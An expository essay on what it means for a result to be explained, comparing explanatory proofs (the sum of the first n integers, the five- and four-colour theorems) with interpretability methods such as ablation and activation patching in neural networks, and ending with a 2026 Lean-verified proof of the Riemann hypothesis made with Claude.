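# Why a result holds: explanation in mathematics and in deep learning

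## What mathematicians ask of a proof and what critics ask of a neural network

Explaining why a result holds is different from giving evidence that it holds. Mathematicians distinguish proofs that only establish that a theorem is true from explanatory proofs, which also show why. A similar distinction applies to neural networks, the programs behind today's image recognisers and chatbots. Tests can show how often a network answers correctly without showing how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability research tries to make networks' behaviour understandable to people. Critics of the technology, some of them mathematicians, argue that until this research succeeds, networks will remain hard to trust and repair.

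### One theorem, two proofs

The sum of the first n whole numbers, 1 + 2 + … + n, equals n(n + 1)/2. For n = 4 the sum is 10, and 4 × 5/2 is also 10.

The textbook proof uses mathematical induction, and Lange (2009) writes it out in two steps in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*. For n = 1, the sum is 1, and the formula gives 1 × 2/2 = 1. If the formula holds for some number k, then the sum of the first k + 1 numbers is k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1). This simplifies to (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula with k + 1 in place of k. So the formula holds for 2 because it holds for 1, for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on for every positive whole number.

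This proof is complete, but a reader can check every line and still wonder where n(n + 1)/2 came from, because the proof starts from a formula somebody had already guessed.

The other proof starts by writing the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. For n = 4:

1 + 2 + 3 + 4

4 + 3 + 2 + 1

If 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 is written above 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, each column adds up to 5. The four columns total 20, which is twice the sum, so the sum is 10. In general there are n columns that each add up to n + 1, so the sum is n(n + 1)/2. The reader can see where each part of the formula comes from. The n + 1 is the first term plus the last, and the division by 2 is there because every number appears twice. Someone who had never seen the formula could find it this way.

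The philosopher Mark Steiner used this theorem to illustrate the difference in a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, *Sum of the first n positive integers* (1999). Steiner wrote that the backwards-and-forwards proof rests on a symmetry of the sequence, so one can put in a different sequence and get a different theorem. With 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, for example, each of the four columns adds up to 18, which makes 72 in total, and the sum is half of that, 36. Steiner took this capacity to generalise as the mark of an explanatory proof, though other philosophers have proposed other criteria.

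They do not even agree on whether inductive proofs explain. Lange quotes Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown, who found them explanatory, and Gila Hanna, who wrote of this same sum that the induction does not show why the formula holds. To get beyond intuitions, Lange gives an equally valid proof that starts at 5 instead of 1. It checks that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 = 5 × 6/2, then shows that if the formula holds for any number, it also holds for the next and the one before. The two proofs differ only in their starting point, so he argues that if one explains the theorem, both do. The case of 1 would then help to explain the case of 5, and vice versa. Explanations cannot be circular, so Lange concludes that neither proof explains the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) records several replies. Alan Baker denies that the two proofs are on a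 par, and Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues deny that a general truth explains its own instances.

The pairing proof also uses induction, but only at a step that nobody finds puzzling. The dots in "1 + 2 + … + n" hide this step. A fully formal version of the proof must show by induction that reversing the sum and adding it column by column works for every n.

Mathematicians care about the difference between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. Their sense of this difference is strong and widely shared, though they have no agreed test for it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the magazine Hobart that formalists accept a theorem once someone has reduced it to axioms and rules of logic, but that many mathematicians would call this beside the point, because the purpose of a proof is to advance human understanding.

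### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called activations.

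A toy spam filter can serve as an example. Its input p is 1 if a message contains the word "prize" and 0 if not, and its input t does the same for "transfer". Two units, A and B, each weigh both inputs, and an output unit weighs A and B to produce a score, for a total of six weights. Suppose training sets the weights so that A equals p, B equals t and the score is A + B. The filter blocks any message with a score of 1 or more.

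Nobody types those weights in. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a learning system by four ingredients: the architecture (the arrangement of units), the data, a task that defines what counts as error, and a learning rule. A common learning rule is

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the error

where the gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over many examples. The filter comes to respond to "prize" because responding to it lowered the error on the messages it trained on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put it in a phrase common in the field: people grow neural networks, they do not build them.

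A neural network can be a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose workings nobody understands, even though every parameter is open to inspection. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, which is more access than most sciences offer, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that networks are structurally transparent and gives two more specific reasons why they are hard to understand. First, researchers often cannot tell at which level to look for the cause of a behaviour: single neurons, the interaction of layers, the course of training or the data. Second, people did not define a network's internal quantities beforehand, the way physicists defined mass and charge.

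One can read off what the filter does from its six weights. For a model with billions of weights, one could in principle print out every multiplication and addition for one input. The printout would be a complete and correct derivation of the output, but nobody would learn anything from it. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who connect understanding with compression, a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets a person predict new ones. The printout is longer than the output it derives and doesn't let a person predict the output for a new input.

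### Removing a part and swapping a part

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, look for the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour. They search for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, such as a known name. They also search for circuits, which are sets of features or components together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. In the toy filter, unit A is a feature for the word "prize". But A being 1 whenever "prize" appears is only a correlation. To find out whether the filter uses A, a researcher has to intervene by changing A and seeing what happens to the output.

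The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a part. When a message contains both words, A and B are both 1, the score is 2, and the filter blocks the message. Setting either A or B to 0 lowers the score to 1, which is still enough to block it. A researcher who stopped here might conclude that neither unit matters, but the message gets through when both are set to 0.

Activation patching copies a value from one run of a network into another. When the filter runs on the two-word message, A is 1. When it runs on a harmless message with neither word, A, B and the score are all 0. If we repeat the second run but overwrite A with the 1 from the first, the score becomes 1 and the filter blocks the message. Unit A is therefore sufficient to trigger a block, even though it was not necessary in the two-word case. Researchers can patch in either direction, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability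 for AI Safety* (2024), the direction affects whether they learn that a component is sufficient for a behaviour or necessary to it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers copy activations from a clean run, where the model succeeds, into a corrupted run, where it fails. Each component needs its own run, so testing every component of a large model takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers use these estimates to choose which components to test by exact patching.

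The choice of replacement value matters. Zero was harmless in the toy filter because A is 0 on ordinary messages, but in a large model a unit may never be at zero in normal use. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) warns that zeroing an activation or adding noise can push a model into states it would not otherwise enter, which would invalidate the conclusion. This is one reason to use an average value or a value from another real input instead.

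Opinions differ on how much a successful patch shows. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents patching as a basis for "definitive causal claims". *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) takes a more modest view from the researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda. In their view, a patch is evidence that a component contributes under one set-up, but not a complete explanation of the model's algorithm. The toy filter supports the modest view, because whether A "mattered" depended on the message and the direction of the swap, and each answer was correct for its own experiment.

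### Four meanings of "explanation"

When people ask for an explanation of what a network did, they may have quite different things in mind.

The sender of a blocked message wants a reason, such as "your message contained the word prize". That reason may be useful and still be a poor guide to how the filter works. If the message also contained "transfer", the filter would have blocked it even without "prize". Nguyen observes that several plausible explanations often fit the same behaviour of a network, and that many of them are constructed after the fact.

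An interpretability researcher wants a causal explanation, an account of what would change if a named part changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an unbroken chain from cause to effect. They distinguish an account that only reproduces the network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. The rule "block if either word appears" reproduces every output of the toy filter, but it doesn't show whether the filter uses two separate units or one.

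A theorist may want to know why reducing a filter's error on old messages also helps it handle new ones. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of this kind is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such a theory would mostly describe aggregates, such as the average error at the end of training. It might hold for thousands of networks without explaining what unit A does in a particular one.

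A short mathematical proof also shows that the toy filter blocks every message containing "prize", including those nobody has tested. If a message contains "prize", then p = 1 and the score is 1 + t. Since t is never negative, the score is at least 1, so the filter blocks the message. Nguyen lists comparable results for real networks, including certificates that the output stays the same under any input change below a certain size. Such methods are either hard to apply to modern architectures or work only where someone can state exactly what correct behaviour is, which is easy for a score of at least 1 but not for fairness to all applicants.

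### The critics' argument

The case against unexplained networks comes down to three claims:

1. Opaque systems are hard to trust.
2. Nobody can fix a network's errors before understanding the mechanism that produces them.
3. More scale, meaning larger models, more data and more computing power, will not solve the problem.

One can accept any of these and reject the others, although critics tend to treat them as one. Gunnar Carlsson of Stanford University and Karen Saxe of the American Mathematical Society make much of the argument in *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence with Mathematics* (2024), a white paper of the society written to inform a one-page brief for the US Congress. They describe neural networks as "black boxes" that produce usable results in a way people cannot comprehend. From this they infer that engineers cannot improve the technology systematically and predictably,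 and that nobody can guarantee that it respects human values. In their example, slightly extending the middle stroke of the 3 on a "35" speed-limit sign led the software in Tesla's Autopilot to read "85", a mistake no human driver would make.

The white paper is more cautious about scale than the third claim. Carlsson and Saxe object that developers use enormous computing resources to try one approach after another until something works, whereas mathematical understanding would find the effective choice first. They are objecting to waste, and a wasteful method can still succeed. The paper also advocates new funding and a larger role for mathematicians, and it gives each of its examples a few lines.

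Carlsson and Saxe's other example is a recruiting tool that, they write, Amazon had to scrap because it was biased against women. They suggest that with enough understanding of its internal workings, the company might well have been able to adjust it and remove the bias. The original report, Dastin's *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women* (2018), drew on five people familiar with the project. An Amazon team had been working since 2014 on programs that gave job applicants between one and five stars. According to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), the company's models had learned from CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men, and by 2015 it was clear that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring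 tool* reports that Amazon did then adjust the tool to treat terms related to women as neutral, but abandoned it by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool would not learn other ways to discriminate.

This history fits the first claim better than the second. The likely source of the bias was visible in the training data without examining the model's internals, and Amazon's engineers corrected the symptom they found. But they could not be sure that there were no others. A full causal account of the tool might have given them that assurance, and Carlsson and Saxe are right to say only "might". Testing the tool on enough pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's sex might also have provided some of that assurance, without any knowledge of the internals.

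A year later, Ralph Furman, who had spent time in both mathematics and AI, made a different kind of complaint in *The Cultural Divide between Mathematics and AI* (2025). Furman wrote it after the January 2025 Joint Mathematics Meeting, the largest gathering of mathematicians in the United States, which had AI as its theme that year. Furman was struck by a "palpable cultural divide" between research mathematicians and people who work on AI in industry, and worried that people enthusiastic about AI's contributions often had a thin understanding of what mathematics is. The discussion continued in September 2026, when three prominent mathematicians, Akshay Venkatesh, Ravi Vakil and Alex Kontorovich, talked on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* about what recent AI-generated proofs demonstrate and what proof and understanding mean.

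Furman's worry is about mathematics and what AI developers take it to be. Critics trained in mathematics or physics often go further and ask for reasons why the networks themselves behave as they do. They state the second and third claims more bluntly than the white paper does. They think hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, will persist until somebody finds out what produces them, however much computing power developers add.

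Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, makes several points that support trusting a neural network without an explanation of how it works. Doctors only partly understand how some treatments work, and medicine earns trust in them through careful testing. Nguyen argues that in AI, testing and monitoring take the place of understanding. The success of scaling has also reduced the practical need for explanations, since a method that scales well tends to keep improving with more data and computing power, whereas the search for a good explanation may fail. But some of Nguyen's other points support the critics. Good test results justify trust only under conditions like those of the test. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Methods for controlling what models do have also failed to keep pace with what models can do.

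### Whether "why" means the same thing in both cases

There is serious doubt about comparing theorems with networks, because a theorem is a necessary truth, while a trained network is an artefact that could have turned out differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts of scientific explanation identify an explanation with a suitable description of causes. This suits networks well, since a researcher can set a unit in the network to 0 and watch the score change, but nobody can change the number 5 to see how a theorem is affected. Some philosophers have tried to extend the causal approach to mathematics by asking what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, for instance if 13 were not prime. They then have to explain what an impossible world would be like and how anyone could know.

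The gap between the two fields is narrower than it first looks. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Given its six weights, the toy filter must block every message with "prize", just as the sum formula must hold. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science, one that applies a naturalist's methods to a formal object. Mathematicians also do something close to an experiment when they vary the assumptions of a proof. If they apply the pairing trick to 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17. The trick fails because these totals differ, which shows that the original proof depended on equal steps between the terms.

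A network still differs from a theorem in that its history explains why it has these weights and not others. Amazon would have had a different tool if it had trained it on other CVs, whereas 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 equals 10 regardless of history. Someone who asks why a network behaves as it does may want to know how the function works or how it came about, and answering one question may not answer the other. Amazon had a good idea of where its tool's bias came from but still could not predict what else the tool would do.

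## The four-colour theorem: a proof that convinces without explaining

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to give countries with a common border different colours on any map. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a point may share a colour. Some maps need all four colours, such as a map of Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany, which all border one another. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and mathematicians have been looking for a better proof ever since.

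### Why five colours are enough

The proof that five colours are enough is much easier, and it introduces most of the ideas behind the four-colour theorem. We draw a dot for each country and a line between two dots if their countries share a border. The result is a planar graph, a network in which no lines cross. Extra lines never make colouring easier, so we can add lines until every region between them is a triangle.

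Euler's formula for planar graphs is dots − lines + regions = 2, counting the outside as a region. When all regions are triangles, a graph with V dots has 3V − 6 lines. Each line has two ends, so if d is a dot's number of neighbours, the sum of d over all the dots is 6V − 12, and the sum of 6 − d is always 12. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) calls 6 − d the curvature at a dot. Since the total curvature is positive, at least one dot has five neighbours or fewer.

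Suppose that some graphs need more than five colours, and take the smallest of them. Remove a dot v with at most five neighbours. The remaining graph is smaller, so five colours are enough for it. If v's neighbours use at most four colours, at least one of the five is left for v.

The only difficult case is when v's neighbours have five different colours, say red, blue, green, yellow and white in order around v. The dots that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green dots form a Kempe chain. If this chain doesn't include v's green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour green, so v can be red. If the chain does include the green neighbour, then the chain and v together contain a closed loop with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow one on the other. No chain of blue and yellow dots can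 cross that loop. Swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain therefore leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, and v can be blue. Either way five colours are enough, so there is no smallest counterexample and hence no counterexample.

Percy Heawood published this result in 1890. Most readers can hold the whole proof in mind and name the two facts it depends on: there is always a dot with few neighbours, and a closed loop divides the plane in two.

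### From one dot to hundreds of configurations

Alfred Bray Kempe had used the same method in 1879 in what he thought was a proof for four colours. It works if v has four neighbours or fewer. If v has five, two of them must share a colour, and Kempe needed two swaps to free a colour for v. Each swap is valid by itself, but the first can alter the chain that the second relies on. Heawood found the flaw 11 years later, as Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts.

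Later proofs kept Kempe's plan but replaced the single dot with configurations, which are groups of adjoining dots with specified numbers of neighbours. A set of configurations is unavoidable if a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

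To show that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians treat the curvature of each dot as an electric charge and let dots pass charge to their neighbours by fixed rules. This method, called discharging, never changes the total charge of 12. For example, suppose that every dot has at least five neighbours, and that no dot with five touches another with five or six. Let each dot with five neighbours, which starts with a charge of 1, give 1/5 to each neighbour, so that it ends with 0. A dot with six neighbours starts with 0 and receives nothing. A dot with seven starts with −1 and receives at most 3/5, because no two dots that give charge touch each other, so at most three of its seven neighbours can give it any. Its charge stays negative, and so does the charge of any dot with more neighbours. No dot then has a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12. So any graph in which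 every dot has at least five neighbours contains either two touching dots with five neighbours each, or a dot with five touching a dot with six.

Paul Wernicke found this unavoidable pair in 1904, but it doesn't prove the theorem. Kempe swaps cannot show that two touching dots with five neighbours each are reducible, according to *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024). Mathematicians had to look for larger configurations.

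George Birkhoff proved the first of these reducible in 1913. It consists of four dots with five neighbours each, arranged in a diamond. Suppose a smallest counterexample contains this diamond. With the diamond removed, four colours are enough for the remaining dots, including the ring of six that surrounded it. There are 31 ways to colour this ring, not counting those that differ only in which colour is which. For 16 of them, the diamond can be put back and coloured immediately. For the other 15, Kempe swaps outside the diamond first change the ring's colouring into one that works.

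A person can check 31 colourings by hand, but a ring of 14 dots, the largest size that Appel and Haken allowed, has 199,291. Appel and Haken first found an unavoidable set of 1,936 reducible configurations and then cut it to 1,482, with more than 300 discharging rules. The computation took 1,200 hours, according to an essay in Boston Review.

In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) used only 633 configurations and 32 rules, but they still needed a computer to prove reducibility. Their proof of unavoidability would take a person a few months to check and a computer a few minutes.

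Georges Gonthier then wrote out the whole argument, including the calculations, for Coq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Anyone who doubts the theorem now has to doubt Coq, the compiler or the processor, which people use and test on many other jobs. Gonthier kept the 633 configurations, so the formal proof gives no new reason why four colours suffice, but it did improve the surrounding mathematics. Gonthier (2008) explains in *The Four Colour Theorem* that arguments about planar graphs often look convincing in a picture but have logical gaps. Closing these gaps led Gonthier to a new theory of planarity that needs no pictures and simplified the proof.

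### Doubt and understanding

Mathematicians disagree about what was wrong with the 1976 proof. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and wrote that doubt had little to do with it. He compared the critics to people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want a list. A piece in *Boston Review* takes the same view and quotes the British mathematician Frank Bonsall, who thought personal understanding was impossible "if part of the argument is hidden away in a box".

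Thurston was not a neutral observer, because he was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the reliability of published proofs.

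Robertson and colleagues wrote that mathematicians had not fully accepted Appel and Haken's proof, partly because nobody could verify the computer's share by hand. They were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part that people were supposed to check. They tried to read the proof, soon gave up, and spent a year writing their own, "mainly for our own peace of mind".

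Some mathematicians remained dissatisfied even after doubts about the proof had faded. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians accepted the 1997 proof immediately, and Gonthier's work left even less room for doubt. The search for other proofs continued, which suggests that doubt was not the whole problem. Robin Thomas, who had helped to write the 1997 proof, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Carsten Thomassen, a graph theorist who helped to find another computer proof in 2026, told Quanta Magazine that he would never stop thinking about a proof without a computer. Thurston played down the early doubts, but he was right about the dissatisfaction that remained.

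### Three accounts of explanation

A good philosophical account of explanatory proof should distinguish the five-colour proof from the four-colour one, but Lange's argument against induction cannot. Ruling out a smallest counterexample is a form of induction, and as with the sum of the first n numbers, one could start it at 5 instead of 1. Any graph with five dots can be coloured with five colours. Removing v extends the result to larger graphs, and the step down to smaller graphs is trivial, because one can add an unconnected dot and then delete it. By Lange's reasoning, the five-colour proof would therefore not explain its theorem. That is hard to believe of such a transparent proof, and anyone who does believe it still needs another way to distinguish the two proofs.

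Steiner's account does better. In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), he argued that a proof can generalise because of a characterising property of something in the theorem, and that the proof must visibly depend on this property. For a map on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, Euler's formula gives 0 instead of 2, so the total curvature is 0 instead of 12. Some dot then has at most six neighbours, and removing such dots one at a time shows that seven colours are enough, though some maps need all seven. The reasoning behind the five-colour proof carries over to a new surface and yields a new number. The four-colour proof also uses the total of 12, but only to show that its list is unavoidable. On another surface the list of 633 may no longer be unavoidable, and the proof does not indicate what should replace it.

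Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that Steiner's test excludes proofs that explain as well as any. Their main example was the intermediate value theorem, which implies that a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between. They thought that its standard proof leaves nothing unexplained, but could not find in it the kind of characterising property Steiner wanted.

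Philip Kitcher holds that to explain is to unify, that is, to derive many results from few patterns of argument. The four-colour proof does surprisingly well by this standard. The five-colour proof follows the same pattern with a tiny unavoidable set, and graph theorists use discharging to prove many other theorems. Kitcher could reply that a pattern must also be stringent, and that this one leaves hundreds of configurations to fill in. But in 2008 Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu raised a similar problem using a pattern that leaves nothing open, Alfred Tarski's decision procedure, which settles every elementary statement about the real numbers by one mechanical method. It is hard to imagine anything more unified, but some algebraists avoid it because they want proofs that explain.

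On Lange's positive account, from *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), a proof explains a theorem if it derives the theorem's striking feature from a similar feature of the set-up. The four-colour theorem is striking because one small number works for every map, however large. An explanatory proof would therefore derive four from something that all maps have in common. All maps have a total curvature of 12 once we have filled them in with triangles, but this guarantees only a dot with at most five neighbours. That is enough to prove that five colours suffice, but to get to four the proof has to go through its cases separately. I think people complain that the proof doesn't explain the theorem because of this reliance on cases, which is not a defect in its logic. The weakness of Lange's account is that different readers may find different features striking.

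### Whether the list is itself the reason

Resnik and Kushner concluded more generally that a proof explains only in relation to a particular why-question, and that mathematicians rarely describe their own work as explaining. The four-colour proof explains why there is no smallest map that needs five colours, but not what it is about the plane that leads to the number four. Mark Zelcer went further in *Against Mathematical Explanation* (2013), arguing that philosophers have borrowed the word "explanation" from science and that it doesn't apply to mathematics in the same way.

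These sceptics are right that "why" can mean several things. But mathematicians who were already certain of the theorem have spent years looking for something more, which they describe as a reason. Their search doesn't prove that a simple reason exists.

A defender of the 1976 proof might say that four colours suffice because there is a finite unavoidable set of reducible configurations, and that people object only to the set's size. The five-colour proof supports this view, since it has the same structure and nobody complains about it.

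The proofs use different lists of configurations. Appel and Haken used 1,482 configurations and Robertson and colleagues 633. John Steinberger, in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), used 2,822, because he allowed only configurations that Kempe swaps alone can reduce. If the theorem held because of the particular configurations, it would have a different reason for each list. If it holds because some such list exists, the list's existence needs explaining too, and so far mathematicians have established it only by producing a list.

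### Long calculations and image classifiers

In *Explanation*, the logician Gilles Dowek (2023) compares the four-colour proof with a weather forecast and a machine-learning image classifier. When a simulation predicts 19 °C in Tokyo tomorrow, its calculation amounts to a proof of that temperature within the simulated world. Each step seems to contain a little of the explanation, but nobody can put the steps together.

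The classifier represents pictures of cats and dogs as points and labels a new picture "dog" if its point is closer, on average, to the dogs than to the cats. Each stored picture seems to contain a little of the explanation, but again nobody can combine these pieces. People would have expected a reason such as the size of the ears or the shape of the muzzle.

Dowek uses arithmetic to show what is missing. Long multiplication proves that 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444, but the row of fours looks like a coincidence until we notice that 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111 and that 36 is 9 × 4. For the same reason, multiplying by 63, which is 9 × 7, must give a row of sevens. Dowek concludes that an explanation first proves a general statement, without going through the cases one by one, and then applies it to the case in question. For 7,678 × 3,706 = 28,454,668 there is no obvious general statement,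 and it is unclear what there would be to explain.

By this definition, the four-colour proof and the classifier fail in different ways. The proof includes a general statement, that every configuration on the list is reducible, but mathematicians can prove it only by checking each one. The classifier has no general statement, though researchers can try to find one. For example, if a classifier has learned to tell crescent moons from full moons, someone might point to the small square of a picture that contains the crescent. They are in effect claiming that any picture with that square in it probably shows a crescent moon, whatever else it shows.

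Dowek also treats explanation as a matter of degree. A proof with two cases can explain, one with 12 explains less, and one with 1,482 explains even less. He requires an explanation's general procedure to be short and quick to carry out, because otherwise a weather forecast, which also applies a general procedure to particular data, would count as an explanation.

But another of Dowek's examples shows that the number of cases is not all that matters. No whole number has a square of 1,800. One proof uses two cases. Numbers up to 42 have squares of at most 42², which is 1,764, and larger numbers have squares of at least 43², which is 1,849. Another proof replaces the first case with a separate check of each number from 0 to 42. The two-case proof explains more because both cases use a general fact, that larger numbers have larger squares. Cutting the four-colour list from 1,482 cases to 633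 shortened the proof without supplying a fact of this kind.

The proof also differs from a classifier in how much each detail matters. The proof would fail if even one of the 633 configurations turned out not to be reducible, whereas deleting one cat picture from the classifier's database would almost never change its verdict on a new picture. A short summary that ignores most of the details is therefore a more realistic hope for the classifier, though it may be only approximately right. Unlike Dowek's classifier, neural networks don't keep the training pictures. Training combines them into weights, which people don't know how to interpret.

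### New proofs since 2024

In November 2024, Carl Feghali posted *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, a 13-page proof that he said people could verify with pen and paper. Thomassen is hoping for such a proof, but experts do not seem to have accepted this one. In October 2026, Inoue and colleagues, including Thomassen, still wrote that all correct proofs use computers.

Inoue and colleagues' own proof, first posted in March 2026, is longer than the earlier ones, with 8,202 configurations. The older proofs guarantee only one place in a graph where a reduction is possible. They showed that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and that these places occur even in flat (zero-curvature) regions, where every dot has six neighbours. A computer can therefore make many reductions at once, and the time it needs to colour a graph with n dots grows roughly as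 n log n, compared with n² for the 1997 method. Ignoring constant factors, a million dots would take about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

The new proof is less certain than Gonthier's for now, because it relies on C++ programs that no proof assistant has checked. It explains less by Dowek's measure, since its list is 13 times as long as the one from 1997, but more by Steiner's, because other surfaces also have flat regions. The team is already trying to extend its methods to maps on a torus.

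## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: certainty before understanding

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had produced it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and published it only as code for Lean, a proof assistant like the one Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem. Within a day other mathematicians were satisfied that it was correct. Readers of the 1976 four-colour proof at least knew its plan, even if they could not follow every case. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the new proof from beginning to end.

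### Primes and zeros

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Around a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to a million therefore estimates how many primes are below a million. The estimate is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, an error of 129. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which is 1,000 in this example.

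Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function in 1859. For s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function has a value everywhere except at s = 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are called the "trivial" zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.8 would add a wave that grows roughly like x^0.8, which is about 63,000 when x is a million.

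The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge's proof also covers a generalized hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that govern the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. It does not cover the wider families of L-functions often included under the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

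### 17 million lines and a four-page note

The release contained 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of code, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. In a four-page note, Alpöge sketched some of the ideas and admitted to not having mastered large parts of the argument yet. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

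Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to publish. Three days later he called this figure a joke, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was about 60,000 pages, still far more than anyone could referee.

### How Lean checks a proof

The part of Lean that checks proofs, the kernel, is a small program that applies only a fixed set of logical rules.

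For example, Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that means "the next number", so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). To check that 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel can apply the second rule twice and then the first:

2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2))

The last expression is the number two places after 2, which is 4. Alpöge's proof is far longer, but it also consists of unfolding definitions and applying rules of logic or theorems that the kernel has already accepted.

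The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. If Claude makes up a step that does not follow, the kernel rejects it. Maier mentions that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which would be a good reason for caution if anyone had to take Alpöge's word for the result. Yates calls formalization a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

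An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step or by adding a new axiom. Lean can list every assumption a theorem depends on, and this list reveals both kinds of gap. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the five main theorems of the release depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### Buzzard's four questions

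Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard explained on the Xena blog how to judge AI-generated Lean code. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), responded to OpenAI's release in October of 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard asked four questions. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem it is supposed to prove? Does the proof get past the kernel only because of a bug? The day after Alpöge's release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, answered all four in the proof's favour in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

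Whether the code compiled was the easiest question to settle, though it took a lot of computing time. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof, a plain list of logical steps that other programs can check.

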